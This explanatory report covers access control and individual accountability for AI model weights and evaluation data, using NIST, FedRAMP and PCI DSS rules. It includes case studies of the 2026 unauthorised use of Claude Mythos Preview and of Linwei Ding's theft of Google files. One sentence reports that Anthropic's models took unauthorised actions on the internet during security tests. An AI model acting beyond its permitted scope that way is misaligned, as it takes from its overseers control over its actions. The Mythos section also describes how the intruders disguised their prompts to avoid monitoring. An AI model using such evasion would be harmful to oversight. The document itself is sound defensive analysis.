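# Access control and individual accountability for model weights and safety-critical data at AI labs

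## What is protected and how an action is traced to one person

Access control means limiting who may use a computer system, open a file or enter a room. Individual accountability is the ability to show which person took an action there, with enough certainty to act on the finding. Banks, hospitals and governments have worked at both for decades. Companies that develop advanced AI models, and the outside groups that test those models, now need both for files that are expensive to make but cheap to copy.

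Access control and individual accountability both make daily work harder. If only one person can open a file, work stops when that person is ill or on a plane. Sharing a password among several colleagues is an easy fix, but it removes the record of who did what. Small teams have the most difficulty, since a group of fifteen engineers rarely has a security department to approve requests at night.

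### The files and keys worth stealing

Weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are the most valuable of these files. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, said that a leading model's weights take up terabytes of storage and expected this to grow. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. That much data fits on a portable drive and takes about four and a half hours to send over a network link of one gigabit per second.

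One copy of the weights is enough for a thief because the expensive work of producing them is already done. Reproducing them from scratch takes the training data, the algorithms and an enormous amount of computing. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use a stolen copy, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND estimated the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word), and the thief might be able to work out the architecture from the file. The developer's usage monitoring and account bans run on its own servers, so they do not apply to the stolen copy, and the developer cannot recall it.

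RAND argued that the large size of weight files makes copying them easier to notice or block, and that most people who work with a model never need to read its weights freely. They can send it questions through an interface that returns only answers. The architecture is much smaller, and an engineer can memorize it and take that knowledge out of the building.

RAND's study covered only weights. Much of the other material that labs and testers guard, like the architecture, is small, so size gives it little protection. For example, a few screenshots are enough to leak private test questions and answers. Testers use these to measure what a model can do, and the measurement is useful only if the model has not trained on them. After a leak, scores can rise without any gain in ability, perhaps without anyone noticing.

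Hazardous test material is more dangerous in itself. To find out whether a model would help someone make a pathogen or break into a power station, testers may need expert-written questions, correct answers and sometimes working attack code. Some testers also need a version of the model without safeguards, because the public version's refusals hide what the model can do. An outsider who obtains a login to this version can ask it for harmful help without having to copy the model.

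Keys also need protection. An encryption key turns a scrambled file back into a readable one. A common type is only 32 bytes long, so two terabytes of well-encrypted weights may be only as safe as that one small key. A signing key produces the digital signature that lets others check that a file came from the lab and that nobody has altered it since. In a table of controls for model weights, RAND recommends encryption together with checks by hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file) and by signature. An attacker who holds the signing key can defeat those checks by putting a valid signature on a tampered file. RAND also recommends regular backups, each of which is another complete copy that the lab must protect.

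These assets differ in what a lab can do after a loss. It can replace a leaked key within hours if it has prepared for that, although files that a thief has already decrypted stay readable. It can commission new test questions, which takes months of expert work. It cannot take back weights or hazardous material, so identifying the person responsible comes too late to prevent the damage.

### The chain from person to log

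Suppose a researcher copies a weights file to an outside server, and a month later someone asks who did it. The answer depends on six steps. In identification, the researcher claims an identity, usually by typing a username. In authentication, the system checks a credential that proves the claim, such as a password or a hardware key. In authorization, the system decides whether that identity may perform the requested action. RAND's *Access Controls* treats these three as the key steps of access control. The other three produce the evidence. The researcher copies the file, the system logs the action, and the log is preserved until someone needs it.

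A username doesn't identify one person if people share it or if the lab reassigns it. If a lab gives a former employee's username to a new hire, the old log entries appear to describe the new hire. For this reason, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) calls for organisations to block the reuse of identifiers for a period that they set. The catalogue comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and private organisations may follow it voluntarily.

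Authentication fails to identify the user when someone steals or borrows a credential. The system checks only whether the password is correct, so the log records the wrong person and nothing in it shows the error. Requiring two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a physical key, makes theft harder but does little to prevent lending.

An authorization that was correct when a lab granted it can be wrong six months later if the researcher has moved to another project and kept the permission. Withdrawing a permission can also take time. NIST notes that when an administrator removes someone from a group, the system may not enforce the change until that person next tries to open a protected file.

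Actions on large files can be hard to trace to one person because people seldom touch those files directly, a weakness that is often overlooked. A researcher submits a job, a scheduling program runs it, and the storage system receives a request from the scheduling program. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, reproduces the current NIST wording on its page *Identification and Authentication (IA)*. The organisation must associate each user's unique identity with the processes that act for that user. Without that association, the log identifies the scheduling program but not the researcher.

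FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* lists what NIST requires in each log entry: the type of event, the time, the place, the source, the outcome, and the identity of those involved. An organisation must also choose which events to record and explain why its choice would support a later investigation. For model weights, those events must include reads, because copying a file doesn't alter it and a log that records only changes would miss the theft.

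An administrator who can read the weights can often delete the log as well, so the people under suspicion are often the ones who can most easily destroy the evidence. NIST's remedies include keeping logs on a separate machine, storing them on write-once media so that records can't be overwritten, and letting only a small subset of administrators manage logging. FedRAMP requires the limit on administrators in Classes C and D, the two more demanding of the three service classes it lists. It requires the separate machine only in Class D and doesn't require write-once media in any class.

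The chain can also break when it crosses from one organisation to another, as it does whenever a lab gives outside testers access. NIST observes that in such cases often only the first system captures the individual's identity, while later systems record only that the request came from an authorised person. The lab may then have a complete log that identifies only the testers' company. To identify the person, it needs that company's records, and NIST suggests that organisations arrange this in advance in their information exchange agreements.

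### Shared accounts, group permissions and service accounts

The term "group access" causes confusion because it can mean either that five people share one login or that each has their own login and belongs to a group that holds a permission. The account name in a log identifies the person who acted only if the logins are separate. Service accounts, which are used by programs rather than people, are a third case.

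| Arrangement | What the log can show | What to do when someone leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Shared account: several people use one login | The name of the account | Change the secret and give the new one to everyone who stays |
| Group permission with individual logins | The person's own username | Close one account |
| Service account: a program uses the login | The name of the program, and the person behind it only if the program passes that on | Change any secret that the person could read |

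Giving permissions to a group whose members log in individually keeps most of the convenience of a shared account. Any member can do the work when another is away, and the log still shows who did it. A service account doesn't weaken accountability as long as only the program uses it. If an engineer copies its password or API key out of a script and logs in by hand, it becomes a shared account, and anyone is unlikely to be watching it because the traffic looks like routine automation.

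### Six people and one password

Six administrators of a storage system share the password to an account called "admin". At 02:14 the log records that "admin" successfully read a weights file. The entry is accurate, but it doesn't show which of the six read the file. WithPCI's *8.2.2 Group, shared, or generic IDs, or other shared authentication credentials*, a third-party page that reproduces payment card industry guidance, describes the same situation, in which anyone in the group who knew the credentials could have performed the action.

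There may be more than six suspects, because a former administrator may remember the password, a current one may have told a colleague, or an intruder may have found it in an old chat message. Other evidence, such as the computer's network address or the building's door records, can narrow the list. But all six administrators may reach the system through the same office network, and a careful thief can choose an hour when several of them are at work. If one of the six was responsible, the other five cannot prove their innocence from the log.

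Departures make it worse. Suppose the six all know the same twelve shared secrets, and four people leave and are replaced in a year. Somebody must change all twelve secrets after each departure, which makes 12 × 4 = 48 changes. With individual accounts, somebody only has to close four accounts. In general, *d* departures require *s* × *d* changes with *s* shared secrets, but only *d* closures with individual accounts.

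That comparison assumes that the four people leave on different dates and that the twelve systems accept one central login. If all four left on the same day, one round of twelve password changes would be enough. If each system keeps its own list of users, every departure means closing twelve accounts, and the total is 48 again. So a good part of the saving comes from single sign-on, which lets people use one login for many systems, and a small team that gives everyone individual accounts without it will find the work tedious. Even then, closing a leaver's account disturbs nobody else, while a new shared password has to reach every remaining colleague and every script that uses the old one. People put off changing shared passwords, and until somebody does it, a former employee can still log in.

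### What the standards allow

The two best-known general standards both require each user to have a unique identity by default, but allow shared accounts under specified conditions.

NIST labels its controls by family and number, so AC-2 is the second control in the access control family. A number in parentheses marks an addition that strengthens the basic control. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 IA-2 Mappings* reproduces NIST's discussion of IA-2, the control on unique identity. According to that discussion, IA-2 does not cover the authorised use of group credentials without individual authentication, but organisations may still require unique identification of the individuals within a group account.

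AC-2 requires an organisation to document which types of account it allows and which it prohibits. NIST lists shared, group, emergency, anonymous, temporary and guest accounts as types it may wish to prohibit. An organisation that keeps shared accounts must have a process for changing their credentials whenever someone leaves the group. AC-2(9) allows only shared accounts that meet conditions the organisation defines, and NIST advises considering the added risk from the lack of accountability before allowing any. IA-2(5) requires each person to authenticate individually before getting into a shared account.

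How strict AC-2(9) is depends on who sets its conditions, and a lab could satisfy it with a very lenient one. IA-2(5) is firmer, but it establishes who entered the account, and if two people are using the account at once, the log may still not show which of them did what. FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* applies the basic AC-2 to all three classes of service but AC-2(9) only to Classes C and D. FedRAMP also applies IA-2(5) only to Classes C and D, so a Class B service can run shared accounts under the basic rules alone.

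The strictest control, AU-10, requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed certain actions. NIST mentions digital signatures as one way to obtain it. A signature shows that somebody used a particular private key, so it can't show which person acted if two people share the key. FedRAMP requires AU-10 only in Class D, where it must cover at least adding, modifying, deleting, approving, sending and receiving data. That list doesn't include reading, though copying a file to another machine arguably counts as sending it.

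The payment card industry is stricter and leaves less to the organisation. Its standard, PCI DSS, protects card numbers and has nothing to do with AI, but its terms for shared logins are among the most exact in print. Requirement 8.2.2, as it stands in the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ D for Merchants* (2024), sets six conditions:

- The organisation prevents use of the shared login except in an exceptional circumstance.
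- Use lasts no longer than that circumstance.
- Someone documents the business reason.
- Management explicitly approves.
- The organisation confirms the identity of the individual before granting access.
- Every action is attributable to an individual user.

The last condition matters most because it requires an outcome, and so covers the case where two people use a shared account at the same time. IA-2(5) leaves that case open because it requires only a step, authenticating each person individually before they get access to the account.

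The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v3.2.1 to v4.0 Summary of Changes* (2022) records that version 4.0 changed the focus of the older requirement to allow shared credentials by exception. Version 4.0 also added a rule, mandatory since 31 March 2025, that a person who logs in by hand through a program's service account must meet the same six conditions. User accounts on checkout terminals are exempt from 8.2.2 if they can reach only one card number at a time, apparently because such limited access does not justify the trouble.

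A shared login can satisfy the sixth condition with the help of a password vault, a program that holds the shared secret. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Does PCI DSS Requirement 8.2.2 allow users to share authentication credentials?* gives a qualified yes and points to such vaults. An administrator logs in to the vault under a personal account and requests the secret, and the vault records who took it and when. If only one person can hold the secret at a time, and the vault changes it afterwards, only one of the six candidates of 02:14 remains. Without that change, everyone who has ever borrowed the secret remains a candidate. The council mentions vaults in particular for emergency accounts, which are privileged accounts that stay unused until normal access fails. WithPCI lists another tool, the command "sudo" on Unix-like systems, which lets a person log in under a personal name and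 run single commands with administrator rights. It is free, and for a small team it removes most of the reasons for sharing an administrator password.

### Deterring, detecting and reconstructing

Accountability can discourage a person from acting, help others notice the act in time, or help them establish afterwards what happened. A log may serve one of these purposes well and another hardly at all.

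A log deters employees more when they expect it to show their personal username, rather than "admin", and expect someone to read it. This works only on people with something to lose. It won't deter an outsider with stolen credentials, because the log will point to the victim of the theft, or an employee who has already arranged a new life abroad. It probably does little against the state attackers at the top of RAND's five security levels. Stopping a determined insider requires a control that applies beforehand, such as two-person approval, where a second authorised person must agree before a sensitive action goes ahead.

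NIST tells organisations to review their logs at an interval they choose and to watch accounts for unusual use, such as logins at odd hours or from odd places. Individual accounts make unusual use easier to spot, because when six people with different routines share a login, almost any hour or location looks normal. The review interval matters just as much. At one gigabit per second, the two-terabyte file can be copied in four and a half hours, so a weekly review will find the theft too late to stop it. An automatic alert on large reads might catch it in time. Late detection still has some value where a loss is reversible, and the PCI Security Standards Council gives faster containment of misuse as one reason for tying every action to one user.

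A lab can reconstruct who did what months after the event, provided the logs still exist. NIST has organisations keep logs for a set period to support later investigations. Logs deleted after 30 days are useless to a lab that learns of a theft in the third month after it happened. A good log identifies the person responsible and shows what else they opened, so the lab knows which keys to replace and which test questions to retire. The lab can also use it to clear colleagues who had the same permissions but did nothing with them.

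## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: a contractor's shared accounts

In April 2026 a handful of hobbyists spent two weeks using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic had restricted it to approved organisations because it is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. By their own account, the hobbyists guessed where the model was and got in with the help of someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor.

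### How the group got in

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, according to *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Under Project Glasswing, selected organisations could use it to find and repair weaknesses in critical software before attackers had similar tools. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organisations.

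By then, a breach at another company, Mercor, had revealed the format that Anthropic used for the online locations of its models. Mercor recruits people to give feedback on AI models and works for several leading developers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that a group known as TeamPCP had compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used. A second group, Lapsus$, used that compromise to get into Mercor and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor afterwards.

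The hobbyists belonged to a private Discord chat channel whose members hunt for information about unreleased models. They run bots that search sites such as GitHub, where programmers publish code, for details that AI companies have left exposed. The group used the leaked format to make an educated guess at Mythos's address, according to a Bloomberg article quoted at length in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*.

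The group needed more than the address to gain access. Bloomberg's anonymous source, apparently a member of the group, also had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through contract work for a company that evaluates those models. Bloomberg did not name the company for security reasons. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model* (2026) adds that the group had first tried several other ways to get in.

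After gaining access, the members asked for things like simple websites and avoided cybersecurity questions, hoping Anthropic would not notice them. The source said the group could also use "a slew of" other unreleased Anthropic models. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and Bloomberg published the story on 21 April. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group still had access at that point.

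### What Anthropic confirmed and where accounts conflict

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (a computer system set aside for outside contractors). It said it had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems. The accounts of the guess, the worker's role and the harmless prompts all come from Bloomberg's source. The live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but it doesn't show how they got in or what they had typed during the previous two weeks.

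The evidence for shared accounts is even weaker, and their use is plausible but unconfirmed. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026) states that the group exploited shared accounts and API keys belonging to authorised contractors. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to prove it may use a service. Hackread reports much the same and adds that the vendors had access for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Both outlets credit Bloomberg. However, the extract that Slashdot reproduces mentions only the worker's own permission, and Anthropic's statement mentions neither accounts nor keys.

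Reports also differ on whether someone lent, misused or stole the credentials. Bloomberg's source described using access that came with the job, which Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* treats as a worker abusing a position of trust. Tom's Hardware reports that the worker got in first and then gave others access to the model, which amounts to lending. Hackread reports that outsiders exploited the vendors' accounts, which sounds closer to theft. Breached.Company's *Mythos Inside*, a weaker source, blames a contractor credential that was overdue for replacement. The account from Bloomberg's source is the best supported, although that person might have reasons not to mention using a colleague's password.

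Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) puts the first unauthorized access on the day of the announcement, and Tech Brew (2026) gives the date as 7 April. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, puts it "just days after" the release but also describes use since launch. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, places it on the day of the model's debut but gives the month as February, which is almost certainly a mistake because the debut was in April.

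Anthropic does not appear to have published the findings of its investigation or named the vendor. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) announced security changes on 31 August, but presented them as a response to later incidents in which Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during security tests. Anthropic has not made public what it changed, if anything, because of the April access.

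### Using a model without holding its weights

The group could send requests to Mythos and read the answers. Nothing reported shows that it obtained the weights.

The group stuck to simple websites because its requests went through systems that Anthropic could monitor. Someone with a copy of the weights would escape that monitoring and could also retrain the model to remove its refusals. A user of the hosted model can try to get around its safeguards with prompts but cannot alter the model.

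A developer can also withdraw access to a model, though it cannot recall copied weights. Anthropic withdrew access twice within a few months of the incident. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* reports that Anthropic immediately cut off a South Korean partner when the White House objected to the partner's alleged ties to China. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that Anthropic switched off commercial and public access within hours, although some American partners kept access to Mythos Preview.

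Unauthorised use does, however, spare a hobbyist the expensive hardware needed to run a model of this size from stolen weights. The group used the model on Anthropic's servers.

Withdrawing access doesn't undo everything either. If an intruder uses the model for one afternoon to find an unknown flaw in a web browser, they still know the flaw after the account is closed. Mozilla used Mythos to identify and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which suggests there are many flaws to find.

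A developer can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers on a large enough scale and training another model to imitate them, a process called distillation. Kim (2026), in *Anthropic Exposes 16M Query Theft Campaign by Chinese AI Labs*, reported that Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fake accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account. A few people building websites for a fortnight would come nowhere near that total, but a well-funded competitor with a leaked shared key might.

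### Which controls would have worked

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Even a small risk per person adds up across that many people. To use invented figures, if 2,000 people have access and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. A lab therefore needs controls that limit a leak as well as controls that prevent one. Counting only people at the approved companies also understates the risk, since the worker in this case came from a contractor that evaluates models.

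**A key per person** would not have kept the group out, because a service treats whoever sends a key as the key's owner. That is also why stolen keys have a market. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* describes resellers who offer Claude at as little as a tenth of the official price, partly by using stolen credentials. With individual keys, Anthropic could still have identified whose key the group was using and cancelled it without shutting out the vendor's other staff. Being identifiable might also have deterred the worker, who asked Bloomberg for anonymity for fear of reprisal.

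**Tying keys to a device or network** would probably have stopped the friends from connecting on their own. In the strongest version, a chip in an approved laptop holds the key and signs each login without releasing it, so the key can't be copied into a chat message. A willing worker could still have typed in the friends' requests or run a program on the laptop to forward them, but every request would then have come from the worker's own machine. Restricting logins to the vendor's network is weaker if staff work from home, because a worker can share the login to that network too.

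**Expiry** of credentials does little to stop a current employee, and Hackread describes the person involved as one. The group got in on the first day, so a 30-day credential would have worked for the entire fortnight. If the credential had expired every hour and only the worker's physical key could renew it, the group would have needed the worker to keep taking part. If Breached.Company is right that the credential was stale, ordinary expiry would have stopped the group. *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, recommends short-lived credentials and stricter handling of contractors' departures.

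Usage alerts could have shortened the two weeks considerably, depending on what triggered them. An alert for suspicious prompts would have missed a request for a simple website, as the group intended, but an alert for any contractor who opened a model outside their assignment would have caught the first request regardless of its content. Such an alert needs the logs that Summer Fowler of IANS calls for, which record which model a person used and why. On a shared account, the alert would not have identified the person, but Anthropic could still have closed the account.

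Whether Anthropic had alerts of this kind is not public. The group still had access on 21 April, which suggests that no alert went off or that nobody acted on one. After separate incidents in a partner's test environment, which it reported in July, Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped it find that problem sooner.

**A random address** would have made the guess fail. If the address had contained a random 128-bit string, trying every possibility at a billion guesses a second would have taken about 10²² years, and the format leaked from Mercor would not have helped. But everyone who legitimately uses an address can see it, and it turns up in scripts, screenshots and browser histories. Kyars (2026) argues that labs should verify who is connecting and assume that everybody knows the address. A random address takes almost no effort to add, so a lab may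 as well use one, but it can't identify who is using it and stops keeping people out once someone shares it.

A guessable address can also help the defender. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of Acalvio, which sells decoy systems, told Hackread that companies should plant traps inside their networks. A lab could put a fake model at the address its old naming format suggests, where legitimate users would have no reason to go. Anyone who followed the Mercor clue would set off an alarm.

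**Separate permission for each model** is missing from that list, and it would probably have mattered most. The group had to guess the address, which suggests that nobody had assigned the worker to Mythos. If so, the system accepted a credential issued for other work. If it had refused access by default and checked whether each person was approved for each model, it would have stopped the group even with a valid key and the right address. The check would have failed only if the worker, or a shared account the worker could use, already had approval for Mythos.

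### Why vendors share accounts

Contractors have practical reasons to share logins. A vendor with 30 evaluators who stay for three months on average would have 120 departures and 120 arrivals a year, or nearly five account changes a week. If the lab takes three working days to approve each new account, an evaluator on a 60-day contract spends 5% of it waiting, whereas a shared password lets them start within minutes. Software suppliers also often charge for each named user, so a vendor whose staff work in shifts may pay for accounts that go unused most of the day.

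The same turnover is also the best argument against sharing a password. To keep former staff out, this vendor would have to change its password about every three days. If it never changed the password, 120 former workers would know it after a year, four times the number of current staff.

A vendor can avoid most of the delay without sharing logins or keys. The lab can agree to trust the vendor's login system, which confirms each evaluator's identity and passes it to the lab. The vendor then opens and closes accounts itself, within limits the lab has set once. For programs that need an API key, the vendor can run a gateway, a server that holds the lab's key and gives each worker a separate token. The lab still sees a single key, but the gateway records who sent each request. The seat problem is mostly about pricing, and a lab that wants to know who is using its models can charge for usage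 instead of per named user.

This arrangement requires the lab to trust the vendor. A careless vendor may leave accounts open after people leave, and whoever administers the gateway can read the key stored in it. Maintaining the system is also a burden for a company of ten. For its most restricted models, a lab can reasonably accept some delay and approve each person itself. If only four of the 30 evaluators need such a model, the same turnover produces 16 new approvals a year, about one every three weeks.

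## Linwei Ding at Google: theft through an employee's own account

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, spent nearly a year copying the company's confidential designs to a personal cloud account. He used an individual login rather than a shared one, on a Google-issued laptop, and Google's systems logged the transfers. Those logs later helped to convict him, but apparently nobody at Google connected them with a theft until almost eight months after the main copying had ended.

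### Designs for AI supercomputers

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he developed software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most widely used to train AI models, run efficiently. His job gave him authorised access to confidential material about the data centres. Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal account.

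The files described how Google builds AI supercomputers. They covered the inner workings of Google's custom AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and the machines it builds around TPUs and GPUs. They also covered a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. None of the seven categories of trade secrets in the indictment included model weights. A competitor could not have used the files to run Google's Gemini model, but might have used them to build better machines for training a rival model.

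Prosecutors said the documents would let Ding skip much of the design work. But Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, found it very implausible that anyone could rebuild the system, or even part of it, from the 105 documents that the government called trade secrets.

The known size of the theft grew as the case went on. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) mentioned more than 500 files. By June 2026 the government's total was 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Even at a generous one megabyte per page, that is 14 gigabytes, less than 1% of a two-terabyte weights file. A one-gigabit link could carry it all in about two minutes. An alarm for very large transfers might catch a theft of weights, but it would probably have missed this one.

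### Two companies in China

In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. He spent the following winter in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he was running his own start-up, Zhisuan, which planned to sell software for managing large groups of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

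Zhisuan joined MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that trains and funds start-ups, and on 24 November 2023 Ding pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. A Zhisuan document from the same week said the company only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. The Justice Department says a MiraclePlus affiliate received 7% of Zhisuan in return for funding. After the US government imposed sanctions on MiraclePlus in October 2026, it denied having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

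### How Google found out

Google first became suspicious of Ding in December 2023, when security staff noticed 66 files going from his work computer to a personal account, according to The Wire China's report on the trial. Some contained information about Google employees, so the staff worried that he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. On 8 December an investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video call. Ding said that he had no other job and was not looking for one. He signed a statement that he had deleted all confidential material in his possession, and Fuller closed the case.

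Google already had the records of the earlier uploads. It found them three weeks later by searching Ding's network activity history, and the same search on 8 December would presumably have found them too. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says that Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he made that copy during the delay, after Fuller had questioned him.

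Google reopened the matter around 29 December, when someone outside the company told it about the pitch in Beijing. Within about an hour Google had suspended Ding's network access, but his laptop still worked the next morning. He entered the campus on a guest badge, tried repeatedly to log in, and deleted thousands of files from the laptop before Google locked it remotely.

The deletion did little to hide what Ding had done, because Google's logs recorded it and the files were still in his cloud account, where the FBI found them in January 2024. A less prepared company might have lost the evidence. Closing an account and locking a device are separate steps, and a suspect can use any gap between them to destroy evidence. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

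### What the records proved in court

Google required two-factor login for work accounts, identified each device before letting it onto the corporate network, and logged file transfers. These records connected the uploads to Ding's login and laptop. He had uploaded the files to accounts he controlled, where the FBI found more than 1,000 of the files. His emails, travel and chat messages provided further evidence.

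The defence conceded in its opening statement that Ding had made the copies, telling the jury that he had taken notes. If six people had shared a password, the main dispute at trial might have been which of them did so. The defence argued that the documents were not really trade secrets and that Ding had never used, sold or passed them on. Prosecutors used the dates in the logs as evidence of his purpose. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that they told the jury Ding uploaded more documents when investors asked for more technical detail.

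On 29 January 2026, the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. To prove espionage, prosecutors had to show that he knew or intended that his acts would benefit the Chinese government. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions on 20 August, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

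The dates had weakened the prosecution's case on this point. The uploads ended in April 2023, but the evidence that Ding meant to work with Chinese state bodies came mainly from that autumn. Chhabria said at a hearing in June that he found it very hard to infer an intention in April from what Ding did in September or October. But MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him describing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

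The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months and that Chhabria thought this too low for what Ding had done. Ding must also repay nearly $190,000, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Both sides have appealed. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department wants the espionage convictions reinstated. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is contesting his conviction.

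### Why a year of copying went unnoticed

Google had software that monitored data leaving its network. Matt Linton, a member of its security team, testified that the way Ding copied the documents removed details the software relied on, such as the author's identity and the original folder. The software could record that a file had left without recognising it as confidential.

Detection was also difficult because Google's monitoring recorded about six million upload and download events a day. On 21 May 2022 Ding uploaded 129 files. If each file counted as one event and the daily total was similar then, his uploads made up about one event in 46,000. A detector that wrongly flagged one event in 10,000 would produce 600 false alarms a day, and analysts would soon stop taking them seriously.

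Counting uploads per person is more promising. Few employees would have a good reason to send 129 files to a personal account in one day, and the count works without recognising what the files contain. It requires individual accounts, since a shared login would hide one person's unusual day. Google could also have blocked all uploads from work laptops to personal cloud accounts, which would have closed the route Ding used, at some inconvenience to other employees.

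Reviewing access logs is easier for a small team. Google has more than 160,000 employees and contractors, so six million daily events come to roughly 37 per person. At that rate, a team of fifteen would generate about 560 log entries a day. Nobody will read that many every day, but one person can look over the fifteen members' daily totals in a minute.

Prosecutors and the defence disagreed about how many people could open the stolen documents. The U.S. Department of Justice said that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), the defence said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Google's confidentiality labels were incoherent. The guilty verdict doesn't settle this. To convict, the jury had to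 accept that Google had taken reasonable measures to keep the documents secret, but a company can take such measures and still give far too many people access.

Wide reading rights let engineers solve problems even when a document's author is on holiday. Narrower access might have kept Ding from some of the chip designs, but not from the GPU files he needed for his job. Two-person approval would be unworkable for documents that engineers read all day.

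### The lent badge

The allegation that a colleague scanned Ding's badge is well supported. After the tip, Google's investigators watched video from the entrance to his building and saw another employee, his former intern, scan it on 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, when he was in China. She told Google that Ding had asked her to do it, and she testified at the trial that he had not told her he was going to China to raise money. The scans came months after the main uploads, so they hid his absence rather than the copying.

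A door reader records which card was used but can't verify who carried it. If an employee lends someone a badge, the log shows the owner in the building, which gives the owner a false alibi but can also make them a suspect if something disappears from the building that day. If the borrower doesn't scan their own badge, the log doesn't show that they were there. Door records placed Ding at work on 8 December, the same day that Fuller saw a dark room on a video call and got the impression that Ding was somewhere else.

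Google had a system that was supposed to generate an "Impossible Location Signal" and notify the security team if an employee's account connected from one place while the same person's badge opened a door in another. Ding's connection from China conflicted with the door records only because of the scans of his borrowed badge. According to The Wire China, Google failed to flag the mismatch. Google also said that it automatically limited network access for employees travelling to China, but Ding uploaded files from there on 2 December.

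The former intern's testimony suggests one reason the scans did not stand out to people in the building. She said that colleagues fairly often scanned each other's badges once Google began requiring staff to come back to the office in 2023. Once a company uses door records to check attendance, staff with no interest in theft have a reason to falsify them. A lab that wants to use these records as security evidence would do better to measure attendance another way. For the few rooms that matter most, it can require a fingerprint as well as a card, or have a guard compare the visitor's face with the photograph on file. A PIN is cheaper but almost as easy to lend as the badge.

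### Whether named accounts deter insiders

Ding had good reason to expect that Google could trace his actions. He had signed a confidentiality agreement, Google trained its staff to protect its secrets, and he logged in under his own name. He also seems to have understood the risk. When a Zhisuan colleague admired the company's pitch in 2023, Ding replied that he wouldn't dare return to the United States for some time. Google's monitoring may have influenced how he copied the files, but it did not prevent him from copying them.

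Ding's prosecution cannot show whether named accounts deter other employees, because those who considered copying files and decided against it do not appear in court records. Measuring deterrence would require comparing similar teams with and without individual accounts or visible monitoring.

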